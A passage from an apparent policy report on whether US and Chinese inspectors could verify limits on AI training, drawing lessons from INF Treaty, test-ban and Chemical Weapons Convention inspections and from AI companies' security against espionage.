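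UNSCOM's dissolution had causes besides spying. Iraq had obstructed the commission from early on, and the Security Council disagreed about sanctions. Ekeus later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that the British government had forced it through despite American doubts.

Iraq was also a defeated country that could not send inspectors to Washington. The United States and China would each have inspectors in the other's data centers, so either could retaliate if it caught the other spying. The threat of retaliation should discourage obvious abuse, but it would do less to deter covert methods like the hidden antennas, which reportedly worked for three years before the press exposed them.

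### How well AI companies keep secrets today

The harm from inspection also depends on how much a rival could steal without it. RAND's widely used five-level scale rates how well developers protect their weights. At level 3, a company can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

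Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But according to Faisal, Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 says that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or governments using previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer's safeguards do. Anthropic took the same position in 2025. Its security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered state programs only when they used broad, untargeted techniques.

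Outside testers have shown that at least some of these weaknesses are real. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Theft is probably getting easier too, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) finds that attackers with AI can work faster and with fewer resources.

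AI companies are tightening their security against espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up "tented spaces" in its offices, and that someone planted a bug in one of its meeting rooms. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch its own employees, and says that people have applied for jobs there under false identities. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. For a company with such rules, admitting officials from a rival state would be a large step.

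Despite these weaknesses, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. A competent spy would try to keep such a theft secret, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. Still, nobody has shown that governments routinely obtain all the secrets they want.

### Does inspection add much to what spies already get?

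Choussat and Khoja propose putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. That is far more access than counting racks would require, but they think it would add little to the leakage of secrets, because employees already move between companies, methods circulate on internal chat systems, and states can bribe insiders or hack in.

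If they are right, inspection harms the leader only through what the rival learns beyond what it would have stolen. In the earlier example, the leader loses 14 in secrets under full access and 7 under managed access. If half of that would leak anyway, inspection adds losses of only 7 and 3.5. Managed access is then worth 8.5 to the leader, compared with 6 for a breakout, and full access is worth the same as a breakout. Better security would therefore make inspection harder to accept, because more of what inspectors learned would be secrets the rival couldn't have stolen.

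The argument depends on how much leaks, and a spy among the inspectors would have advantages over a hacker. Access would be easier, because the company grants the permissions and explains its own systems. It would also be broader. An inspector under Choussat and Khoja's plan could read every code repository and question the people who wrote the code, while a hacker may reach only one repository and have to guess what matters in it. The spy would also get better information, because inspectors check that records are genuine, while stolen files may be incomplete or planted.

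An inspector is also harder to stop than a hacker. A company that finds a hacker can fix the security hole and call the police, but a government that suspects an inspector has to make an accusation it may be unable to prove. If it shuts the inspectors out, it risks losing its permission to train.

Choussat and Khoja's case is strongest for algorithmic secrets, because employees who leave a company take what they know with them. It is weaker for weights, since poor defenses do not prove that anyone has stolen them. It has hardly any support for military workloads, because the security reviews covered two commercial developers and provide no evidence of how secure classified clusters are. The published evidence is also about American companies, so it gives Beijing little reason to believe that its own secrets have already leaked.

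## When did Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors in?

Fear of spying kept American and Soviet inspectors out of each other's nuclear weapons sites for about three decades. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019), the official history of the US inspection agency, reports that American negotiators proposed on-site inspections throughout that time, but few agreements before the late 1980s included any. Moscow was the main opponent for most of that period. When the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1987, American agencies began to object.

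### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing and began talks on a permanent ban. Other countries could detect tests in the air from their fallout, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

Moscow at first insisted on a veto over inspection visits. It later dropped the veto, and by spring 1960 the main open questions were the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. Soviet forces then shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of settling these questions at that May's summit (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Both countries resumed testing in 1961.

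In December 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, thinking he was accepting an American proposal. Soviet diplomats had understood the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, to say that two to four would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

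The difference between three and seven inspections affected the odds of catching a secret test. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), the head of the US arms control agency expected 40 or 50 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union each year and thought other information might rule out as many as half. If 25 remained, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 12 percent chance of finding the test and seven would have a 28 percent chance. With three secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 33 and 65 percent, and politicians had to decide which odds were good enough.

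Khrushchev complained that the West wanted to bring in spies. He had some grounds, since President Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), President Kennedy offered any reasonable safeguard against espionage on the way to a site, and admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections were so difficult for Moscow. Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Moscow wanted to hide weakness, as the Admiralty did between the wars, so a state that is behind in AI may also have a lot to lose from disclosure.

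In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind whose ban would have required inspectors. The dispute over the number of inspections may not have been the only obstacle to a full ban. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a treaty even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections.

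### Moscow says yes and Washington retreats

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, threatened Western Europe. American Pershing II and cruise missiles, which began arriving there in 1983, could reach Soviet targets very quickly.

Moscow had already accepted some inspection. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, an agreement among 35 countries, four-person teams could inspect large military exercises, and the host had no right to refuse. Only five such inspections took place in 1987. Watching troops on exercise also revealed much less than entering a missile plant.

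The United States asked for far more on March 12, 1987, including short-notice visits to declared sites, a permanent presence at some of them, and inspections of any other site where it suspected hidden missiles. American officials estimated that about 200 Soviets would be stationed at six to 14 American facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S* (1987). That week, Secretary of State George Shultz said that verification was easy to talk about, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter."

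In April the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered Shultz inspections that went beyond what Washington was prepared to accept, according to records of the talks published by the National Security Archive (2019). The Soviet negotiators in Geneva offered less. Their draft treaty left out inspections of suspected sites and gave few details, according to the US arms control agency's account of the talks, which Staples (1988) circulated in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*. The agency wrote this account for the Senate, which was then considering the treaty, so the agency had reason to credit American persistence.

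One demand in the Soviet draft, that inspectors also have access to private plants, was awkward for Washington. The American plan for suspected sites covered only places that either government owned or operated. That included nearly every Soviet factory but missed many American weapons plants, because private contractors owned them.

Gorbachev's reasons were mostly political. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued in February 1987 that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened President Reagan, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. Gorbachev also wanted to move on to much larger cuts in long-range weapons. The Soviet military supported the treaty partly because it would remove the American missiles that Soviet leaders considered most threatening.

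In late August, the United States withdrew its demand for permanent inspectors at Soviet missile plants and sharply limited inspections of suspected sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy had demanded a ban on such inspections wherever Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany also wanted to keep Soviet inspectors away from their bases. A Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin-Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Time also reported that some hard-liners had supported the original demand because they expected Moscow to reject it.

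The administration gave a different reason, that inspection had become easier once Gorbachev agreed in July to eliminate these missiles worldwide. This was true, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that it was the secondary reason and that opposition from intelligence agencies and allies was the main one. Under the earlier plan, each side could have kept 100 warheads on longer-range missiles, so inspectors would have had to distinguish permitted missiles from extra ones. Under a total ban, any such missile was a violation, and the bases and production lines that supported them would close.

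### What the inspectors could see

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could visit only the sites that each country had declared, and could check only for weapons the treaty covered. Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, including sites in allied countries. The National Security Archive describes the inspections as based on the American "any time and place" proposal, but the final rules were much narrower, as Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the US inspection agency, stressed in *The INF Treaty*.

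Inspectors had extensive access within those sites. Soviet negotiators had first wanted them only to count the missiles they were shown, but eventually agreed to let them look inside any structure or object large enough to hold a banned missile, stage or launcher. Escorts from the inspected country accompanied the teams throughout. Soviet officials said at first that the SS-20 was too unstable to leave its climate-controlled canister, then took one out and separated its stages so that Americans could measure and weigh them. During a later inspection at a secret Soviet test site, several of Lajoie's inspectors sheltered from a rainstorm inside a missile canister.

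The treaty also created a permanent inspection post in each country. In October, the Soviet negotiators disclosed that the SS-20's first stage looked much like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. An assembly plant at Votkinsk had made the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25. Moscow therefore revived the American idea of posting inspectors at the plant gates. In return, Soviet inspectors could watch the Hercules company's plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

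Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at its post, for at least three years and at most 13. They monitored the gates and perimeter, not the assembly work inside. At Votkinsk, the Americans used cameras, sensors in the ground and an infrared device that recorded the shape of departing cargo. They measured missile canisters leaving the plant and could open eight a year. They could also X-ray every canister to make sure none contained an SS-20 disguised as an SS-25.

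At Magna, Hercules was still making other rocket motors. A double fence separated the former Pershing area from the rest of the plant, and Soviet inspectors watched its exits. They checked anything large enough to contain a Pershing at the main gate, while smaller items left through two other monitored exits. This protected most of the plant's other work. The Americans at Votkinsk had to examine the SS-25 to rule out an SS-20, so they learned something about a missile the treaty did not restrict.

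American planners expected that running the system would take up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. The inspection agency also had a deputy director for counterintelligence, chosen by the head of the FBI, because the United States expected some of the Soviet inspectors it had accepted to be spies.

### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1988 the two countries tried out a verification method before making it binding. They had signed treaties in 1974 and 1976 limiting underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons but had not ratified either treaty. The Reagan administration argued that the United States could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough to know whether they were under the limit.

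In the Joint Verification Experiment, each government let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. The first took place in Nevada in August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Washington preferred a method in which technicians ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicated the size of the explosion. Seismic stations recorded the same tests from a distance, so the scientists could compare the two methods.

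The scientists had to work out in practice where equipment could go and what data it could collect. Negotiators then wrote new verification rules, and both treaties took effect in December 1990. The United States and China could try something similar with AI before agreeing to any limits. Each could do a training run of known size on a cluster with no secret work, while the other tested whether its own meters measured the run correctly. Success would show that the equipment worked under those conditions, but not that either country would accept it at its most sensitive sites.

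### Who inspects under other treaties

The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna worked for the two rival governments, as is usual in a treaty between two countries. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyzes a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The database covers 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

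| Who inspects | Finding |
|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95 percent of mechanisms in two-country treaties |
| An international institution | 4.9 percent in two-country treaties, 47.4 percent in treaties with more members |

Two governments can arrange to inspect each other, but this is difficult among many countries. A neutral institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that transmit data, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new international body for AI that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity could trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

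These figures describe what treaties contain, which is weak evidence about what governments would accept for AI. The database does not record proposals that governments rejected. A count also gives a permanent post the same weight as an occasional visit. *Trust but Quantify*, a companion piece by Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), points out that verification tools are not all equal. Some of the percentages also rest on very few cases. There are only 99 mechanisms in total, so 4.9 percent of those in two-country treaties can be at most four.

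Institutions may also use remote monitoring more because of the work they do than because of who runs them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material that stays at known sites for years, so cameras and seals work well. The American inspectors at Votkinsk used cameras too, although they worked for a rival government.

### What carries over to AI

Inspectors can count AI chips because they are physical objects. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the problems of checking them would be no worse than those governments managed with nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. The preparation for AI would have to include ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can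 strengthen later. Washington and Moscow inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, but Russia eventually suspended inspections under New START, the last of the long-range treaties.

Counting chips would tell inspectors less about compliance than counting missiles did. An SS-20 was illegal wherever inspectors found it, while a chip would be legal and only some of its uses would be restricted. Inspectors could also watch the gate at the Votkinsk missile plant because an SS-20 had to leave through it on a rail car, whereas a finished AI model can leave a data center through a cable. Gate inspections would be more useful at chip factories, but chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

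The United States gave up searching for hidden missiles partly because the INF Treaty banned every missile it covered. A complete halt to frontier training would have the same advantage, because any large run inspectors found would be a violation. Once training resumed, they would have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones, much as they would have had to do with missiles under the earlier plan. Governments would therefore probably need more access to data centers than they did during the halt.

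A secret training run may also shift the balance of power more than hidden missiles would have. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, but both kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hidden SS-20s would not have given Moscow a decisive advantage. If governments expect an AI race to produce the lasting lead that Daley describes, they will demand a higher chance of catching a secret training run, which requires more intrusive inspections.

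Private ownership is likely to be a bigger problem for AI than it was for missiles. Washington opened part of a private plant in Utah to inspectors, but that plant made missile parts for the government. AI data centers serve many customers who have nothing to do with weapons. According to the arms control agency's account, access to private property was also one of the reasons the United States retreated in 1987, when far fewer companies were involved.

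*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, although technology has limited it too. The INF Treaty supports this. Tape measures, scales and cameras were available long before 1987, but the treaty had to wait until both leaders wanted one. The test-ban talks fit the argument less well, because better seismology would have left fewer suspicious tremors to inspect. Technology affected how much access an agreement needed, but leaders still had to decide whether to grant it.

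Panda and McKeon want technical work to begin even while an agreement looks unlikely. In 1987 the United States presented its inspection plan 12 days after Gorbachev agreed to negotiate a separate missile treaty, and he and Reagan signed it less than nine months later. A chance for agreement on data centers could be just as brief, and could pass before the less intrusive inspection equipment was ready.

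## How does managed access work under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members. Each may demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. But under the treaty's managed access rules, the inspected state may hide anything unrelated to chemical weapons if it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. These rules came out of the same conflict between inspection and secrecy that made Washington retreat in the 1987 missile talks.

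### From "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

Regular visits to declared plants cannot find undeclared ones. In *Verification and Compliance* (1984), a paper for the negotiators in Geneva, the United Kingdom argued that the treaty therefore needed challenge inspections too. Two months later the United States tabled a draft treaty that would have let inspectors go anywhere at any time. The British government praised the draft for setting a strict standard, but the Soviet Union refused to negotiate on it, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament. Britain offered a compromise that July, and the later talks on challenge inspections drew largely on it, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Disarmament Policy*).

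After Moscow accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987, Western defense ministries had to think seriously about what inspectors might see at their own bases. Britain ran trial inspections at military sites to find out and, as far as it knew, was the first country to do so (Hansard, 1989). The trials tested whether a sensitive site could prove its compliance and still protect national security, a minister explained (Hansard, 1990). Britain later held two joint trials with Germany and others at civil chemical plants, all listed in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

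John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summed up the lessons for an expert workshop, including that no building is too sensitive for its owner to allow some form of access (proceedings in Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). If that is right, a treaty does not have to exempt any site as long as it lets owners limit what inspectors see.

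In July 1991 the United States submitted a new proposal with Britain, Japan and Australia (Hansard (1991)). It gave the inspected state more control than the American position of 1984 had. The final text, completed in 1992, still exempts no site, but it slows inspectors down and requires them to negotiate what they may see. The United States also pressed for a clause that lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches, according to the legal scholar Masahiko Asada, writing in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

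### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention establishes the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of its Verification Annex sets the timetable. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry out the inspection. Hour 0 in the table is when the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, usually an international airport.

| Deadline | What happens |
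|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The OPCW's Executive Council may stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW's Director-General tells the inspected state which site the inspectors want to see |
| Hour 0 | The inspectors arrive and explain their mandate |
| Hour 12 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Hour 24 | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
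| Hour 36 | The inspected state brings the inspectors to the perimeter |
| Hour 108 | The inspected state lets them inside |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The inspected state receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits the final report |

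The accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The request must name the accused state and the point of entry, give the size and type of the site, and explain the suspicion. The accusing state can withhold the exact location until the Director-General needs it for the 12-hour notice. The accused state may therefore learn that inspectors are coming before it learns where they are going, although if it is cheating, it can presumably guess which site they will inspect.

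The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so. Abstentions and absences therefore help the inspection go ahead. The council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, either the United States or China could on its own block an inspection of itself.

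The next dispute is likely to be over the perimeter, the line on a map around the area that inspectors want to examine. The requested line must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state can propose a different line, but it must include all of the requested area. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expects that Syria would have asked for a much narrower perimeter, which this rule forbids. A state has more to gain from a wider perimeter, which keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait and gives a cheating state more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the inspected state's line becomes final, but the inspectors keep their right to enter the area they first asked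 for.

While the two sides negotiate, the inspectors watch the exits. They may photograph and log departing traffic, and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. They may also check departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. In a trial at a commercial chemical plant, described at the workshop, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums, and anyone could have driven documents out in a car. The inspected state does this monitoring itself until the inspectors reach the perimeter, an arrangement the OPCW considers "utterly lacking in credibility."

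A state can take up to five days to let inspectors inside, counting 12 hours' notice and another 108 hours after that. Asada cites arms control experts who think this delay is tolerable because chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up. Computer records are easier to erase than chemical traces, which modern detectors can find in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning, as long as inspectors can get to the right vessel.

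The final report covers the facts and how much access and cooperation the inspectors received. The inspected state sees a draft and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of the version it circulates. The Executive Council then considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to help pay for the inspection. In serious cases of cheating, Article XII of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lets the members together recommend collective measures or refer the matter to the United Nations.

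### What the inspected state may hide

Once the inspectors are inside, they negotiate with their hosts over each place they want to enter. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitution and to what its national security requires. Part X lists measures it may use to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
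- covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- logging off computers and turning off devices that display data
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the products they break down into, are present
- having inspectors pick a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms at random, instead of seeing all of them
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into part of the site

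An inspected state that uses any of these measures must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might, for example, lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It must not use its constitution or national security as an excuse to conceal a violation.

The inspectors, for their part, must start with the least intrusive method that could work. They may not look for clearly irrelevant information or keep any that they collect by accident.

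The inspected state also has some control over who inspects it. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the team. Under the Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, each member state receives the names and nationalities of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to reject any of them, without giving a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once it has received notice of an inspection, it must accept the assigned team, so it cannot use objections to delay that visit.

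The accusing state may ask to send an observer, who can be one of its own citizens. The observer may stay in touch with the accusing state's embassy, hear what the inspectors are finding and make recommendations to them. Inside the site, the observer sees only what the inspected state allows. The inspected state can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

Observers are probably the biggest espionage risk in the system. They work for the accusing state and are not bound by the inspectors' duty to protect confidential information. In one British trial, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information.

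### A suspected production line next to a military secret

The workshop in Tucker used an invented case that shows how these rules might work against an uncooperative state. In this case, the United States suspects a fictional country of making nerve agents at an undeclared plant. The plant is part of a chemical complex with about 50 buildings, one of which is a laboratory that does confidential work for the government.

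The host delays as long as the treaty allows. It keeps the first four inspectors at the airport until the other 26 arrive and the host has examined the team's equipment. The team reaches the site at hour 33 but does not go inside until hour 108. The inspectors then find that the host has sent all the workers home. The host says this will make it easier to move around, but the inspectors can now interview only the manager.

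The host lets the inspectors see five of the laboratory's 15 rooms, which they must choose at random. All five are empty. On the way out, the lead inspector notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it. The host refuses because the inspectors have used their five choices.

If one of the 15 rooms contained illegal work, a random choice of five would miss it two times out of three. Some of the experts thought random selection was wrong for this site. It works best on buildings that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as storage bunkers, where a cheat cannot know which ones the inspectors will open. Laboratory rooms differ, so several experts suggested that the inspectors should have walked past every room with the doors open before choosing five.

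Suppose the high-security area contains a new radar component and nothing illegal. The host could cover the component, switch off the screens and let one inspector walk through. The inspector would look for things that production requires, such as reaction vessels, strong ventilation and waste disposal. If a cover was large enough to hide a vessel, the host could lift a corner. The team could test a wipe from a drain for listed chemicals only. It would then have good evidence that there was no production line, but would learn little about the radar.

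If the area contained a production line, the host could not make most of these offers without exposing it. A host that rejects every alternative therefore looks more suspicious than one that refuses full access but offers something else. Rejecting them all does not prove a violation, since an innocent government may be too cautious.

The method works less well when the military secret is itself chemical, such as a new rocket fuel. The inspectors' main instrument can run software that hides part of its results, with five levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, it shows only whether a chemical on the treaty's most restricted list is present, without naming it. The chemist using the instrument then cannot tell whether the match is exact or whether the machine is working. The software would also miss a new nerve agent that is not on the lists.

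Time also limits the evidence inspectors can gather. The OPCW estimated that they could collect and analyze five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. In the hypothetical case, the host refuses to let inspectors sample some suspicious drums but allows samples from the waste-treatment plant, which show no listed chemicals. The inspection ends with several questions unresolved. The host declares itself innocent and demands that the United States pay its expenses, lost profits and damages.

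### What trial inspections have found

Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had held trial challenge inspections by 2002. The British found that hosts gained credibility by being open wherever they had nothing to protect, but if they seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected they were being steered. Hosts also did better to admit they did not know an answer than to guess.

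Companies often received inspectors better than the military did. Chemical plants gave some of the best opening briefings during routine inspections, while American military sites gave some of the worst during trials because their staff tended to say as little as possible. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

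The trials are good evidence that a site can show inspectors a good deal while protecting its secrets, but much weaker evidence of how an inspection would go after a real accusation. The hosts had agreed to take part and had little to lose if the inspectors found something odd. The teams had only about ten people, while a large site might need 30 or more. The workshop's participants thought a real violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of any building that contained filled chemical weapons, because refusing access would be less politically damaging than getting caught.

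### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

In 1992, some people involved expected states to request at least three or four challenge inspections a year in the treaty's early years. No state had requested one by 2020, when Greengarden's article came out, and no request is publicly known since. The OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections at declared sites over the treaty's first two decades.

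Perfect compliance is an unlikely explanation for this, because governments have repeatedly accused each other of cheating. At a 2003 conference of the treaty's members, the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical weapons and named Sudan as a concern, but it did not request an inspection of either country.

One likely reason is fear that the accusation would fail. If inspectors found nothing, that would not prove Iran innocent, but much of the public would probably think it did. Asada argues that the United States would then find it harder to justify unilateral action against Iran. This explanation fits the US position during the negotiations, when it opposed letting the Executive Council or the full membership rule on whether a violation had occurred. Under the final text, the council can only "address" concerns about possible violations.

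A country that requests an inspection also risks a retaliatory request. Iran responded to American charges in 2003 by accusing the United States of breaking the treaty. Cuba has accused the United States of violations at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, and could ask the OPCW to inspect the base. A retaliatory request would be particularly awkward for the United States because American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow.

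Greengarden suggests that several countries could request an inspection together, so that no single one would attract retaliation, and expects the Executive Council to block a baseless request made in revenge. Joint requests might help, but the council is less reliable protection. The accused country would need 31 votes to stop the inspection, which makes it hard to shield an innocent country as well as a violator.

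Governments may also be protecting their spies. An accuser must give the OPCW "all appropriate information" behind its concern, and anything it gives the Executive Council is likely to leak. The treaty sets no standard of evidence and does not require the accuser to reveal its sources, so an accuser could make a vague request. But inspectors would then have little idea where to look on a large site in 84 hours, which makes a failed accusation more likely.

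Syria is a useful test of these explanations. In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, including the Barzah research center near Damascus. They had enough intelligence to aim 76 missiles at Barzah alone, so they could easily have drawn a perimeter around it for an inspection request. Thousands of videos of chemical attacks were public, so a request did not have to rely on secret sources. Fear of exposing intelligence therefore does not explain this case very well.

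A failed accusation was a more realistic danger. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice in 2017, under a special decision of the Executive Council, and had seen nothing that broke the treaty. Syria had more than five weeks' notice before the first visit, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have come with much less warning, but if it had also found nothing, the allies would have had a weaker case for bombing the site.

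Members can also raise concerns more quietly. One state can ask another for clarification, directly or through the Executive Council, and the other must answer within 10 days. Several states have settled their concerns this way. A request is less politically damaging than an accusation, but it also gives a cheating state warning to remove the evidence. This option probably explains why many minor cases never led to a challenge inspection, but it doesn't explain why the United States never requested one in Iran, which it publicly accused, or in Syria, which it bombed.

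Members disagree about whether a state must try these routes before requesting a challenge inspection. The treaty says that states "should, whenever possible" do so, without affecting their right to an inspection. The European Union reads this as advice, and the negotiating record supports that reading, because an earlier draft said "shall". China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultations first. India argued that challenge inspections should not be routine, comparing them to entering someone else's house. Britain wanted them used regularly, arguing that an inspection that never happens will not deter much.

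The lack of challenge inspection requests itself discourages states from making one. After decades without any, the first request would be a major accusation and would attract worldwide press attention, so a government needs a much stronger reason to make it than if the OPCW had carried out a few challenge inspections each year from the start.

### Does an unused right show that states accept intrusion?

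The convention shows that governments were willing to accept the risk of intrusive inspections. They signed a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into any site and gives the host government no veto, and several spent years preparing their most secret buildings for such a visit. They would probably not have done so if they had thought the right to demand an inspection was meaningless. But each government could also expect rivals to hesitate to use that right, and nobody knows how many governments would open a secret site if inspectors arrived. The American law that lets the president refuse an inspection suggests that at least one major power had doubts.

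The thousands of routine inspections are better evidence of what states will tolerate. They are less intrusive than challenge inspections and do not begin with an accusation. Several proposals have tried to allow inspections of undeclared sites without an accusation. In 1989 Britain suggested letting any member request one at any site. Developing countries rejected the idea because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and would have brought more inspectors to their factories. South Africa proposed something similar in 2000. The International Atomic Energy Agency, however, gained such a power in 1997 through an optional agreement that lets its inspectors visit other sites to resolve questions about what a state has declared.

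Asada suggests that a country could start by requesting a challenge inspection of a friendly country over some technical question. The visit would set a precedent without causing a crisis.

Tying inspections to resuming AI training would avoid much of this problem at declared data centers. A state that wanted to train would need the inspectors' approval, so no rival would have to accuse it. Finding a secret data center would still depend on one government being willing to accuse another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no government has been willing to do that through a challenge inspection, even when it was ready to go to war over the same suspicion.

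## Why did the chemical industry support inspections of its own plants?

Many of the Chemical Weapons Convention's routine inspections take place at private plants, yet America's largest chemical companies lobbied for the treaty. Their trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), represented more than 90 percent of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals. In *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, Remillard (1997) quotes a CMA executive who found that senators were surprised to hear "of all people, the chemical industry representative" defending the treaty.

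The senators had some reason to be surprised. Part of the industry made chemical weapons during the First World War, and it later lobbied successfully to stop the Senate from ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use in war. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

### From opponent to co-author

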